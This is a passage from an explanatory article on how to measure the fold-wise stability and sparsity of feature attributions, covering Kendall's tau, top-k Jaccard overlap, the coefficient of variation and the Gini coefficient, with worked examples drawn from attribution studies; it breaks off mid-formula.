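# Measuring the Stability and Sparsity of Feature Attributions: Kendall's Tau, Top-k Jaccard Overlap, the Coefficient of Variation and the Gini Coefficient

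## Attributions, folds and the four measures

A feature attribution scores how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output. The inputs, or features, can be things like the activity of a gene, a blood test result or the voltage at one electrode. Researchers use attributions to find out what a model relies on, and in medicine and biology they often also treat the highest-scoring features as a finding about the disease. But the scores describe only one model, and a second model trained on slightly different data may rank the features differently.

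Papers on the stability and sparsity of feature attributions often use four measures. Kendall's tau and top-k Jaccard overlap measure how well two rankings of the features agree. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures how much the scores change in size from one model to the next. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the total score in a single list is divided among the features.

### From one prediction to a profile

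Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives a simple example in which a model predicts the prices of flats. The model predicts €300,000 for one flat and €310,000 on average, so the attribution has to account for a difference of −€10,000. The park nearby contributes €30,000, the area of 50 square metres contributes €10,000, the second-floor position contributes nothing, and a ban on cats contributes −€50,000. These four scores add up to −€10,000. The scores are signed and apply only to this flat, so the same model would give different scores to a flat without the cat ban.

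To learn what a model relies on in general, people usually explain many predictions, drop the signs and average. The lecture slides *Global SHAP* lay this out as a table with one row per sample and one column per feature. The importance of feature $j$ is the average of the absolute values in its column:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the score of feature $j$ in sample $i$, and $n$ is the number of samples. The resulting list of non-negative numbers, one per feature, is an attribution profile.

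A profile can differ a good deal from the explanation of any one case. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained a model to predict whether a student will answer an exercise correctly, using thirteen features of the exercise and the student's history. The model gave one struggling student a probability of 0.108. The two most negative scores, in log-odds (a rescaling of probability), were −1.254 for accuracy over the last ten exercises and −1.221 for earlier accuracy on the same skill. The averaged profile would mislead a teacher who used it to explain this student's prediction, because problem difficulty ranks first in it, at 0.594, and recent accuracy only fourth, at 0.173.

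Averaging also hides rare effects. A feature that contributes 5 in one sample out of a hundred and nothing in the rest has an average of 0.05, the same as a feature that contributes 0.05 every time. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) warn in *Summarize with Caution* that the mean absolute score can obscure harmful behaviour confined to one group, such as older patients. All ten developers they interviewed in a preliminary study used such averages somewhere in their work. Two profiles can therefore agree closely while the explanations for individual patients differ, and none of the four measures will reveal this if the input is a profile.

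### Explanation methods in brief

An explanation method is a procedure that produces attributions. The scores for the flat are Shapley values, which come from game theory. The cat ban's score comes from predicting the price with and without the ban, while some of the other features keep the flat's own values and the rest take values from a randomly chosen flat. In one such draw, the prediction is €310,000 with the ban and €320,000 without it, so the ban contributes −€10,000. The Shapley value is a weighted average of such differences over every combination of the other features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP applies this idea to model predictions in general and provides faster ways to estimate the values. DeepSHAP, their approximation for neural networks, works backwards through the layers and combines scores for small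 components into scores for the inputs.

LIME makes many variants of one input by switching parts of it off, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu, with sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

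Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up each feature's gradients along the way (how steeply the output responds to that feature) and multiplies each sum by the distance the feature has moved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. As described in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It weights the activity patterns in the last convolutional layer by their gradients, sums them and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse attribution map, which lays out scores over positions in the input. Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one patch of the input, or replaces it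 with a neutral value, and measures how much the output changes.

Permutation importance yields a profile directly, without explaining individual predictions. It shuffles one feature's values across the samples and measures how far the model's performance falls, as scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* describes.

### Why one cross-validation gives several profiles

Researchers normally run cross-validation to estimate how well a model will predict new cases. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) describe the K-fold version in *Cross-validation*. It splits the data at random into K separate parts of equal size, called folds. Each fold serves once as the test set for a model trained on all the other folds. This produces K models, built by the same procedure but each trained without a different fold. Explaining each model gives K profiles. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow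 Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) is a typical case. It uses five folds, computes one profile of mean absolute SHAP values per test fold, and compares every pair of profiles, reporting a Kendall's tau of 0.70 to 0.83 on three data sets.

Those profiles are not fully independent, because their training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their samples; with ten folds, they share eight ninths. In one simulation by Bates and his co-authors, confidence intervals for prediction error that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, because the usual formula ignores the correlation between folds. Attributions come from the same overlapping training sets, so agreement among five profiles is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be. Some papers also use "fold" loosely.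 In the study by Padi and colleagues, the "folds" are repeated random splits of the same students, and the test sets overlap as well.

### Why the profiles ought to agree

Suppose a paper reports that a gene matters for the course of a cancer. If the gene drops off the list of important genes when a different fifth of the patients is held out of training, the result depended partly on which patients were in the training set.

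Cancer researchers have had this worry about lists of genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer data sets into one of 1,372 samples, drew random groups of patients from it and listed the 100 genes with the strongest statistical link to survival in each group. Two lists overlapped by 1.33% on average with groups of 100 patients, and by 16.56% with groups of 600. The second figure is probably inflated, because two random groups of 600 from this pool share about 260 patients.

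Yet the predictions were much more stable than the lists. Classifiers that Kim built from different groups of 100 patients agreed on 83.3% of outcomes, and those built from groups of 500 agreed on 96.52%. His explanation is that many genes rise and fall together, so many different lists carry the same information. The stability of the list therefore matters little to a doctor who only wants a prognosis, but it matters to a biologist who wants to know which gene to study.

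Some recent gene studies check whether the same genes recur across folds. *Identification and validation of key host genes associated with porcine H1N1 infection* records the top 20 genes for four algorithms in each of five folds and treats a gene that appears in only one fold or model as probably spurious. *Mechanistically informed machine learning links non-canonical TCA cycle activity to Warburg metabolism* keeps only genes that the model selected in at least seven of ten folds before computing SHAP values.

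### Stability, agreement, sparsity and faithfulness

Stability, in the definition that *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) takes over from earlier work, is the robustness of a method's feature preferences to differences between training sets from the same source. Fold-wise stability is the version that cross-validation makes available: one explanation method, K models, and the question of how similar the K profiles are. (A method with a random element, such as LIME, can also give different answers for the same input and the same model. DFKI, the German AI research centre, catalogues separate metrics for that.)

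Cross-method agreement compares different explanation methods on the same model. Methods can disagree even on a toy problem. For example, suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each number, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who offer this example, say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Both methods would give the same answers on every run, so each is perfectly stable even though they disagree.

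A study can report both how stable a feature ranking is across folds and how closely two attribution methods agree, and the two results can differ. *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, a paper on insurance claims, reports an average rank correlation of 0.91 between SHAP rankings across five folds and an average overlap of 80% between the top ten features under SHAP and under permutation importance.

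A profile is sparse if many features have zero or negligible attribution, and concentrated if a few features hold most of the total. The student profile above is fairly concentrated, since four of its thirteen features hold about two thirds of the total, but even the least important feature has about 1%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin limit the number of features in a LIME explanation because readers like short explanations, whereas Shapley values spread the credit over all the features. A sparse explanation may therefore reflect the choice of method more than the model.

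Faithfulness is how well the attributions reflect what the model uses, and stability doesn't measure it. A method could ignore the model and return the features in alphabetical order, with the scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, for every fold. Its Kendall's tau and top-k overlap would both be 1 and its CoV would be 0, which are perfect values, but the list would contain no information about the model. The Gini coefficient wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the method's designer could choose scores as concentrated as they liked.

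Real methods can come close to this. *Saliency Maps* describes a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues of whether image attributions depend on the model and its training data. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, failed the test, while Grad-CAM passed. A method that fails behaves much like an edge detector, which highlights outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned. The chapter adds that later work found such evaluations inconsistent with one another, so the result for any single method is not final.

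Testing faithfulness requires a different experiment. Padi and colleagues removed the top five features, retrained the model and measured its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.647, compared with an average of 0.750 when they removed five random features instead. The top-ranked features clearly mattered to the model's performance, but removing the top five by a cruder importance measure built into the same model also gave 0.647.

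Even a faithful attribution can mislead about the world. An older version of one of the data sets contained duplicate rows, which leaked the correct answer into the feature for recent accuracy. That feature ranked first in the profile, with 1.384, but fell to fifth, with 0.213, after the repair. The first attribution was faithful because the model had used the leaked feature. Reshuffling the students would not have removed the problem, since the duplicates ran through the whole data set. Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

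### The four measures

Stability alone needs more than one measure. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), a test with 100 resamplings of a synthetic vehicle data set gave a Kendall's tau of only 0.22 over all the features, while the top eight were the same every time. Tau and top-k overlap can therefore give opposite impressions of the same explanation, and neither measures how much the scores themselves vary. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) measures this variation with the CoV over 100 random splits. The CoV was below 0.12 for the ten leading features of a data set the paper rates as strong, but between 0.18 and 0.41 for one with 145 students.

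*Utilizing stability criteria* cites a count of at least 16 stability measures for feature selection, and a warning that researchers may drift towards whichever one makes their method look best. It helps to know what input each measure takes, and *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) sorts them on that basis.

| Measure | Question | What it takes in | Range | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
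| Kendall's tau | Do two profiles put the features in the same order? | Order of all features | −1 to 1 | Higher is more stable |
| Top-k Jaccard overlap | Do two profiles have the same k leading features? | The two top-k sets, without their order | 0 to 1 | Higher is more stable |
| Coefficient of variation (CoV) | How much does a feature's score vary across folds, relative to its mean? | Size of one feature's score in every fold | 0 upwards; the maximum depends on the number of folds | Lower is more stable |
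| Gini coefficient | How unevenly do the features share the total? | Sizes of all scores in one profile | 0 to just under 1 | Higher is more concentrated; no bearing on stability |

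## Preparing attributions from several folds for comparison

The four measures need one profile per fold, and how those profiles are produced affects the results. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a neural network to detect depression from the EEG recordings of 140 people. They cut the recordings into two-second segments, each with 19 electrodes and 400 time points, so each explanation contains 7,600 scores. Thousands of these explanations have to be condensed into one profile per fold, with one number for each of the 19 electrodes.

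### From signed scores to a profile

Averaging signed scores can hide an important feature. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Those differences add up to zero over the whole data set, so the signed scores do too, however large the coefficient is.

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but only if the researcher does it before averaging. An EEG signal swings above and below zero many times in two seconds. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies averaged gradients by the signal, so its scores tend to alternate between positive and negative. If an electrode has equal numbers of +3 and −3 scores, averaging over time first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3. Šarčević and Frid take absolute values first, then average over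 time points, people and folds, in that order.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of an effect. Padi and colleagues studied data from a tutoring platform for two periods, labelled 2009 and 2012. A longer gap since the student's previous exercise lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer in the 2009 data and raised it in the 2012 data. This feature's values in the profiles are 0.089 and 0.032, which do not show the reversal. If an effect reversed in this way between two folds, none of the four measures would reveal it. Plotting signed scores against feature values separately for each fold would show it.

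The order of averaging matters when groups differ in size. Suppose one person contributes 900 segments with an average score of 1 for some electrode, and another contributes 100 segments with an average of 5. Pooling all the segments gives an average of 1.4, while averaging within each person and then across people gives 3. The second figure is usually better in a medical study, because the people are the sample and the segments are repeated measurements of them.

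Averaging over folds has to come after any measure of fold-wise stability, since an averaged profile no longer contains the differences between folds. (It can also have a lower Gini coefficient than the separate profiles.)

### Scaling, with a small example

Profiles from different folds can have different totals. A prediction's SHAP scores add up to its difference from the average prediction, so a model that makes more extreme predictions tends to have larger scores throughout, even if it relies on the features in the same proportions.

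Many comparisons need only the proportions, and dividing each score by its fold's total gives them. To make every fold add up to 20, the scaled score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = 20 \times \frac{I_j}{\sum_{m} I_m}$$

where $I_j$ is the feature's average absolute score in that fold. Take a model with five features, A to E, and three folds:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
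| Fold 1, raw | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Fold 2, raw | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Fold 3, raw | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| **Fold 1, scaled** | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| **Fold 2, scaled** | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| **Fold 3, scaled** | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Scaling keeps the order and ratios of the scores within each fold, so it has no effect on Kendall's tau, top-k overlap or the Gini coefficient. It changes the CoV because it changes how a feature's score compares from fold to fold. Feature D has the same raw score in folds 1 and 2, but its scaled score rises from 2 to 4 because the other features shrank. Both versions are valid, since raw scores measure how far the feature moves the predictions and scaled scores measure its share of the total.

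An alternative is to divide each model's scores by the largest one, as *CASHomon Sets* (2026) does when comparing permutation importance across many models that perform about equally well. Every score then depends on the leading feature. Feature E has 1/20 of the total in both fold 1 and fold 2, but dividing by the maximum gives it 0.125 in one and 0.143 in the other.

Scaling can also hide differences in the raw totals. The total in fold 2 is half that in fold 1, perhaps because the fold 2 model learned little and makes nearly the same prediction for everyone. A paper that scales its profiles should therefore include the raw totals as well. With permutation importance, shuffling a useless feature can improve performance by chance and produce a negative score. Taking the absolute value would make that noise look like importance.

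### Which samples to explain

Researchers can explain each model on its own test samples or explain all the models on one fixed set. Šarčević and Frid use each fold's own test samples. This way, the explanations can cover the whole data set while each model is explained only on samples it did not train on. But the profiles can differ because the samples differ, even if the models are identical. With 140 people and five folds, each test set has only 28 people, so a few unusual ones could shift the profile.

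Selecting samples by outcome adds another difference between folds, because each model makes its own mistakes and the selection therefore also depends on the model. Šarčević and Frid, for example, applied Integrated Gradients only to true positives, the segments that the model had correctly assigned to depression.

A fixed set removes these differences. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) trains several random forests on samples of 3,000 cases each and computes every model's permutation importance on the same 600 cases. The size of the fixed set also affects how certain the ranks are. In another test on bike-sharing data, the paper explains a single model with 50 samples and then with 1,000, and the smaller set leaves several ranks uncertain.

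In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, each sample is in K−1 of the training sets, so no sample is new to every model. A fixed set should therefore come from samples set aside before cross-validation, which leaves less data for training. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns that pure-noise features can look important when researchers compute importance on training data. An overfitted model has used the noise to fit the training samples, so shuffling the noise makes the model perform worse on them.

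### What can differ between folds

Two profiles can disagree for at least four reasons, and each has its own test:

| Source of variation | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Training samples | Train on different samples with the same seed; explain one fixed set |
| Random seed of the training | Retrain on the same samples with different seeds; explain one fixed set |
| Samples explained | Explain one model on several different sets of samples |
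| Randomness in the explanation method | Explain one model on the same samples several times |

The seed sets properties such as a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training samples, and it can affect attributions more than the choice of training samples does. Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, trained networks on 13 coral samples with 90,579 molecular measurements each and selected the measurements with the largest gradients. He scored the agreement between selections on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Agreement was 0.13 to 0.30 between folds with the same seed, but only 0.00 to 0.06 between seeds in the same fold, probably because networks with the same seed start from the same weights and 20 rounds of training did not remove the effect of those weights. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but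 the result suggests that using one seed in every fold can make attributions look more stable than they are.

The background samples are an easily overlooked source of variation. Many versions of SHAP use them to stand in for features whose values are hidden from the model. Šarčević and Frid draw 40 new background samples from the training data in each fold, so their DeepSHAP profiles may differ partly because of the draw. Padi and colleagues used two variants of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees. One needs no background, and the other draws 1,000 training rows in every run. In the 2012 data, the variant with a background had the larger standard deviation across runs for 11 of the 13 features. The redrawn background is one possible reason, though the two variants also compute somewhat different quantities. Using the same background in every fold would remove this source of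 variation.

### An experiment with a fixed test set

*The Attribution Impossibility* tests what happens to unstable rankings when the test samples stay the same. The data set describes 569 breast tumours by 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Many of the features are strongly correlated, which is the condition for the paper's impossibility theorem. The models are trained with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A pair of features counts as unstable if its flip rate, roughly how often retraining reverses the pair's order, is above 10%.

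With varying test sets, the researchers used each of 50 seeds to split the data into new training and test samples, and 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. With a fixed test set of 20% of the data, they trained 50 models on the remaining 80%. They changed only the seed, which determined the random 80% of rows that each tree used, and 102 pairs (23%) were unstable.

The paper attributes about 63% of the instability (102 of 162 pairs) to randomness in the models and the rest to the change of test samples. The design can't support that division, because fixing the test set also fixed the training set. The gap of 60 pairs therefore combines the effects of different test samples and different training samples.

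Another experiment in the same paper shows that the training samples matter. Across 50 models that differed only in their training samples, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when the models differed only in the seed. The experiment with the fixed test set also varied only the seed but found 102 unstable pairs, so the counts depend on details of the set-up. A cleaner test would be to set some samples aside, train models on different parts of the rest, and explain each model separately on its own test samples and on the samples set aside.

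The two percentages may use different definitions of a flip. Elsewhere the paper defines the flip rate as the share of models that put a pair in the less common order, which can't exceed 0.50. The highest rate with varying test sets is 0.500, but with the fixed test set it is 0.51. A rate of 0.51 is possible if the flip rate is the share of *pairs of models* that disagree, because when 50 models divide 25 to 25, 625 of the 1,225 pairs disagree. Under that definition, three dissenting models out of 50 are enough to make a pair unstable, compared with six under the first definition. If only the fixed-test-set percentage uses the looser definition, the true gap is wider than the one between 23% and 37%.

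The researchers also used this data set to test the explanation method's own randomness. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any kind of model by sampling. They explained one neural network 20 times, each time with a different background of 50 samples, and 11% of pairs were unstable. Backgrounds of 200 samples reduced this to 4%. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from the models. Repeating the explanation on a single model is a worthwhile check because it needs no retraining.

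### Why five folds are not five replications

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to a learning procedure, across the models it produces when the training data vary. Stability across folds concerns the procedure. Ideally, we would train each model on a completely new sample of patients or students, but cross-validation reuses one data set.

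Each training set contains K−1 folds and shares K−2 of them with any other training set. The overlap is therefore (K−2)/(K−1), which is three quarters with five folds and grows with the number of folds. More folds tend to make the attribution profiles more alike even when the data and the type of model stay the same, so a Kendall's tau from ten folds is not directly comparable with one from five.

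The comparisons also overlap, because each of the five profiles appears in four of the ten pairs. Suppose four folds give identical rankings and the fifth has a tau of 0.5 with each of the others. Then six of the ten taus are 1 and four are 0.5, so their mean is 0.8. The usual formula for ten independent values gives a standard error of 0.08, but all the variation comes from a single model. Reporting all ten values is more informative than reporting a mean with an error bar.

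For the average importance of one feature, there is an approximate correction. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed it for comparisons of learning algorithms, because most tests ignored the variation caused by the choice of training set. Molnar, Freiesleben and König brought corrected intervals to permutation importance, and Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, also apply them to mean absolute SHAP values. The variance of a feature's average importance over $K$ models is

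$$\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the feature's importance between models, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the sizes of the test and training sets. Without the correction, only $1/K$ stands in the brackets. For five test sets that are each a quarter the size of the training set, the bracket rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Golchian and Wright say that the correction depends on strong assumptions that often fail in practice, but that it still improves the estimate. In their simulations, 95% intervals without it generally contained the true value too rarely. They tested it on random splits and bootstrap samples, not on K-fold cross-validation, and it does not apply to an average of pairwise taus or overlaps.

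### The knowledge-tracing study

The study by Padi and colleagues shows how easily researchers can overcount their evidence. It used five random splits for each of three seeds, or fifteen runs, with 70% of the students in training, 10% in validation and 20% in testing. An earlier version of the paper treated the runs as independent observations and reported confidence intervals as narrow as ±0.001 for the AUC. The revised version instead resamples the students 1,000 times and recalculates the AUC each time. The main model's interval is now about ±0.002 for the 2012 data (18,022 students) and ±0.007 for the 2009 data (2,062 students).

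The fifteen runs use only seven different splits, because the sum of the seed (0, 1 or 2) and the run number (0 to 4) determines the split. Seeds 0 and 1 share four of their five splits. The authors acknowledge that some splits recur. They also switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, and according to *The Attribution Impossibility*, XGBoost then produces the same ranking whatever the seed. The perfect rank correlation between seeds in the 2012 data is therefore weak evidence of stability, because it compares averages over largely the same splits.

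The agreement between different splits is better evidence. Spearman's rank correlation, an alternative to Kendall's tau, averaged at least 0.99 in both data sets, which suggests that the ranking does not depend much on which students were in the training set. This doesn't show that the ranking will hold for next year's students, since every split mixes earlier and later exercises.

### Repeated splits and the bootstrap

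Repeated random splits and the bootstrap are the main alternatives to K-fold cross-validation. The bootstrap draws as many samples as the data set contains, but puts each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. Xiang, Shi and colleagues use the samples left out of each draw for the explanations. The designs differ in how much the training sets overlap:

| Design | Share of the data in each training set | Overlap of two training sets | Samples available as a test set |
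|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold cross-validation | 80% | 75% | Each sample once |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 90% | 89% | Each sample once |
| Repeated 80/20 splits | 80% | 80% on average | A random 20% each time |
| Bootstrap | About 63%, some repeated | About 63% on average | The remaining 37% or so |

Repeated splits have the advantage of letting the researcher choose the number of runs. More runs make the average steadier but add no new data. All 100 splits of the smallest data set in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, for example, use the same 145 students. For corrected intervals, Burk and colleagues cite recommendations of 10 to 15 runs, or of 25 runs with 90% of the data for training.

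*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why relying on a single split is risky. On a cancer data set, three different splits all gave perfect classification, but the three highest-ranked genes changed from split to split. *RoSHAP* also reports a simulation of 600 samples with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal. A SHAP analysis of one split gave the strongest of these ten features a score of zero and ranked it 669th.

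They then ranked the features by a score that rewards large and consistent attributions across bootstrap runs. The strongest feature came second with ten runs and first with 1,000. Ten runs were too few for the weakest signals. The lowest-ranked of the ten features came 317th after ten runs and 85th after 1,000. Bootstrap profiles will often vary more than profiles from five folds, because each model learns from fewer distinct samples and the training sets overlap less. A lower tau from a bootstrap study therefore does not necessarily mean that the method is less stable.

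## Kendall's tau: agreement over the whole ranking

Kendall's tau compares two profiles one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both profiles put the same one of the two features higher, and discordant if they disagree. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n_c$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Two profiles with the same order have a tau of 1, and two with opposite orders have a tau of −1. The sizes of the scores matter only because they determine the order.

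The five features in the example form ten pairs. Their ranking is A, B, C, D, E in fold 1; A, B, D, C, E in fold 2; and B, A, C, E, D in fold 3.

| Folds | Discordant pairs | Concordant | Discordant | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | C–D | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | A–B, D–E | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | A–B, C–D, D–E | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |

The mean tau is 0.6. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0 means that 50% of the pairs agree, and a tau of 0.6 means that 80% agree, not 60%.

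### Ties

A pair is neither concordant nor discordant if one of the profiles gives both features the same score. In practice this happens mostly at zero, when a model or an explanation method uses only some of the features. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, sets out two ways to handle it. Tau-a is the formula above, which keeps tied pairs in the denominator. Tau-b adjusts the denominator:

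$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{N - t_1}\;\sqrt{N - t_2}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second profiles. Suppose two identical profiles of five features each have one tie, between D and E. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant, so tau-a is 0.9, while tau-b is $9/\sqrt{9 \times 9} = 1$.

Tau-a and tau-b are equal when there are no ties. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default, so the formula in a paper can differ from the one used to compute its results. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula for tau-a but use SciPy's function. They also keep only the ten largest LIME attributions, although one of their data sets has 16 features. If the other six count as zeros, they are tied, and tau-a and tau-b can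 differ.

Tau-b can be misleadingly high for sparse profiles. Suppose a model has 100 features, and the same ten have non-zero scores in two folds but in exactly opposite order. The 90 unused features form 4,005 pairs that are tied in both profiles, so tau-b excludes them. Of the remaining 945 pairs, 900 consist of a used and an unused feature and are concordant. The other 45 are pairs of used features and are discordant, so tau-b is 855/945, or 0.90, whereas tau-a is 0.17. A report of tau for sparse profiles should therefore include the version used and the number of features with a score of zero.

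SciPy's function needs the scores (or ranks) of both profiles, with the features in the same fixed order. An easy mistake is to pass it lists of feature numbers sorted by importance. This also produces a value between −1 and 1, but that value is generally not the tau between the two profiles.

### Random rankings

If two rankings are random and have no ties, tau is 0 on average, with a variance of

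$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The standard deviation of tau between two random rankings is 0.41 for 5 features, 0.17 for 19 (the number of electrodes in the EEG study) and 0.07 for 90. The same tau is therefore much stronger evidence of agreement in a long profile than in a short one. For example, five features have only 120 possible orders, of which 14 (12%) have a tau of at least 0.6 with any given ranking and five (4%) have a tau of at least 0.8.

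The mean tau over several folds is less likely to be high by chance than a single tau. For three random rankings, the mean of the three taus has a standard deviation of 0.41/√3, or 0.24, so the example's mean of 0.6 is 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by √3 is valid only for random rankings, because with real profiles one unusual fold can affect several taus at once.

But models from different folds can agree more than random rankings would simply because they share most of their training data. If a useless feature happens to correlate with the outcome in the shared samples, several models may rank it highly. A stricter comparison would shuffle the outcomes once, repeat the whole cross-validation and compute tau between the new profiles. Any agreement that remains can't come from a real relationship between the features and the outcome. The variance formula also assumes that every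 order is equally likely, which is unrealistic for smooth attribution maps, where neighbouring positions have similar scores.

### Spearman's correlation

Many papers report Spearman's rank correlation instead of tau, or next to it. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in the two profiles. In the example it is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three pairs of folds, compared with taus of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Spearman's correlation is usually the higher of the two when rankings broadly agree, so a threshold for one should not be applied to the other.

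Because Spearman's formula squares the differences, it penalises one long move more than many short ones. Take ten features. If each odd-ranked feature swaps places with the one below it, Spearman's correlation is 0.94 and tau is 0.78. If the top feature drops to last place and the others each move up one, Spearman's correlation is 0.45 and tau is 0.60. Mikriukov and colleagues use tau for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's correlation for overall trends. (Their taus compare explanations of one input before and after a disturbance, with the model unchanged, so they are not comparable with taus between folds.)

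I would not make much of the choice between them. Both use only ranks, and neither gives the leading features any special weight.

### Five folds of network traffic

The taus of 0.70 to 0.83 in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* come from LightGBM, a decision-tree model that the researchers trained to recognise attacks in records of network traffic. Each value is an average over the ten pairs of folds:

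| Data set | Features | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Standard deviation of tau for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 48 | 0.830 | 91.5% | 0.10 |
| CICIDS-2017 | 90 | 0.797 | 89.9% | 0.07 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 52 | 0.705 | 85.3% | 0.10 |

All three values are far above what random rankings would give. UNSW-NB15 has the lowest, even though it has 200,000 records and the model classifies them almost perfectly. A single feature, the time-to-live value set by the sender, nearly separates attacks from normal traffic on its own, with an AUC of 0.989. Tau may be lower because, when a model relies mostly on one feature, small differences determine the order of the rest.

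One group of features also has a less stable ranking than the overall figures suggest. The paper proposes a set of entropy features, which describe how varied the traffic is, and each data set has between 7 and 12 of them. Spearman's correlation between folds is 0.84 to 0.94 for all features but only 0.57 to 0.66 for the entropy features alone. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to the small number of features and to swaps among features with similar scores. A reader who cares about the entropy features therefore can't rely on the tau for the whole profile.

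The stability analysis covers three of the paper's four data sets. It omits CICIDS-2018, the one data set on which the models detect fewer than half of the attacks.

### Near-ties

Tau gives every reversed pair the same weight, however close the two scores are. Suppose six features score 102, 101, 100, 99, 98 and 97 in one fold, and the same scores in reverse order in another. Every pair is discordant, so tau is −1, the value for complete disagreement. Yet no score has changed by more than about 5%, and in both folds the model relies on the six features almost equally.

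Tau can also stay at 1 when the scores change substantially. If each feature's score is twice that of the next, every score can rise or fall by 30% without changing the order.

A pair of features' contribution to tau depends on the gap between their scores relative to how much the scores vary. Suppose the stronger feature leads in a share $p$ of all possible folds, and the folds are independent. Two folds then agree on the order with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The difference, $(2p-1)^2$, is the pair's average contribution to tau. If the stronger feature leads in three quarters of folds, for example, the pair contributes only 0.25 on average.

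Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure these gaps directly. They run an explanation method many times on the same input and estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. The distance between two features is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the distance and the contribution to tau both follow from the gap between the means:

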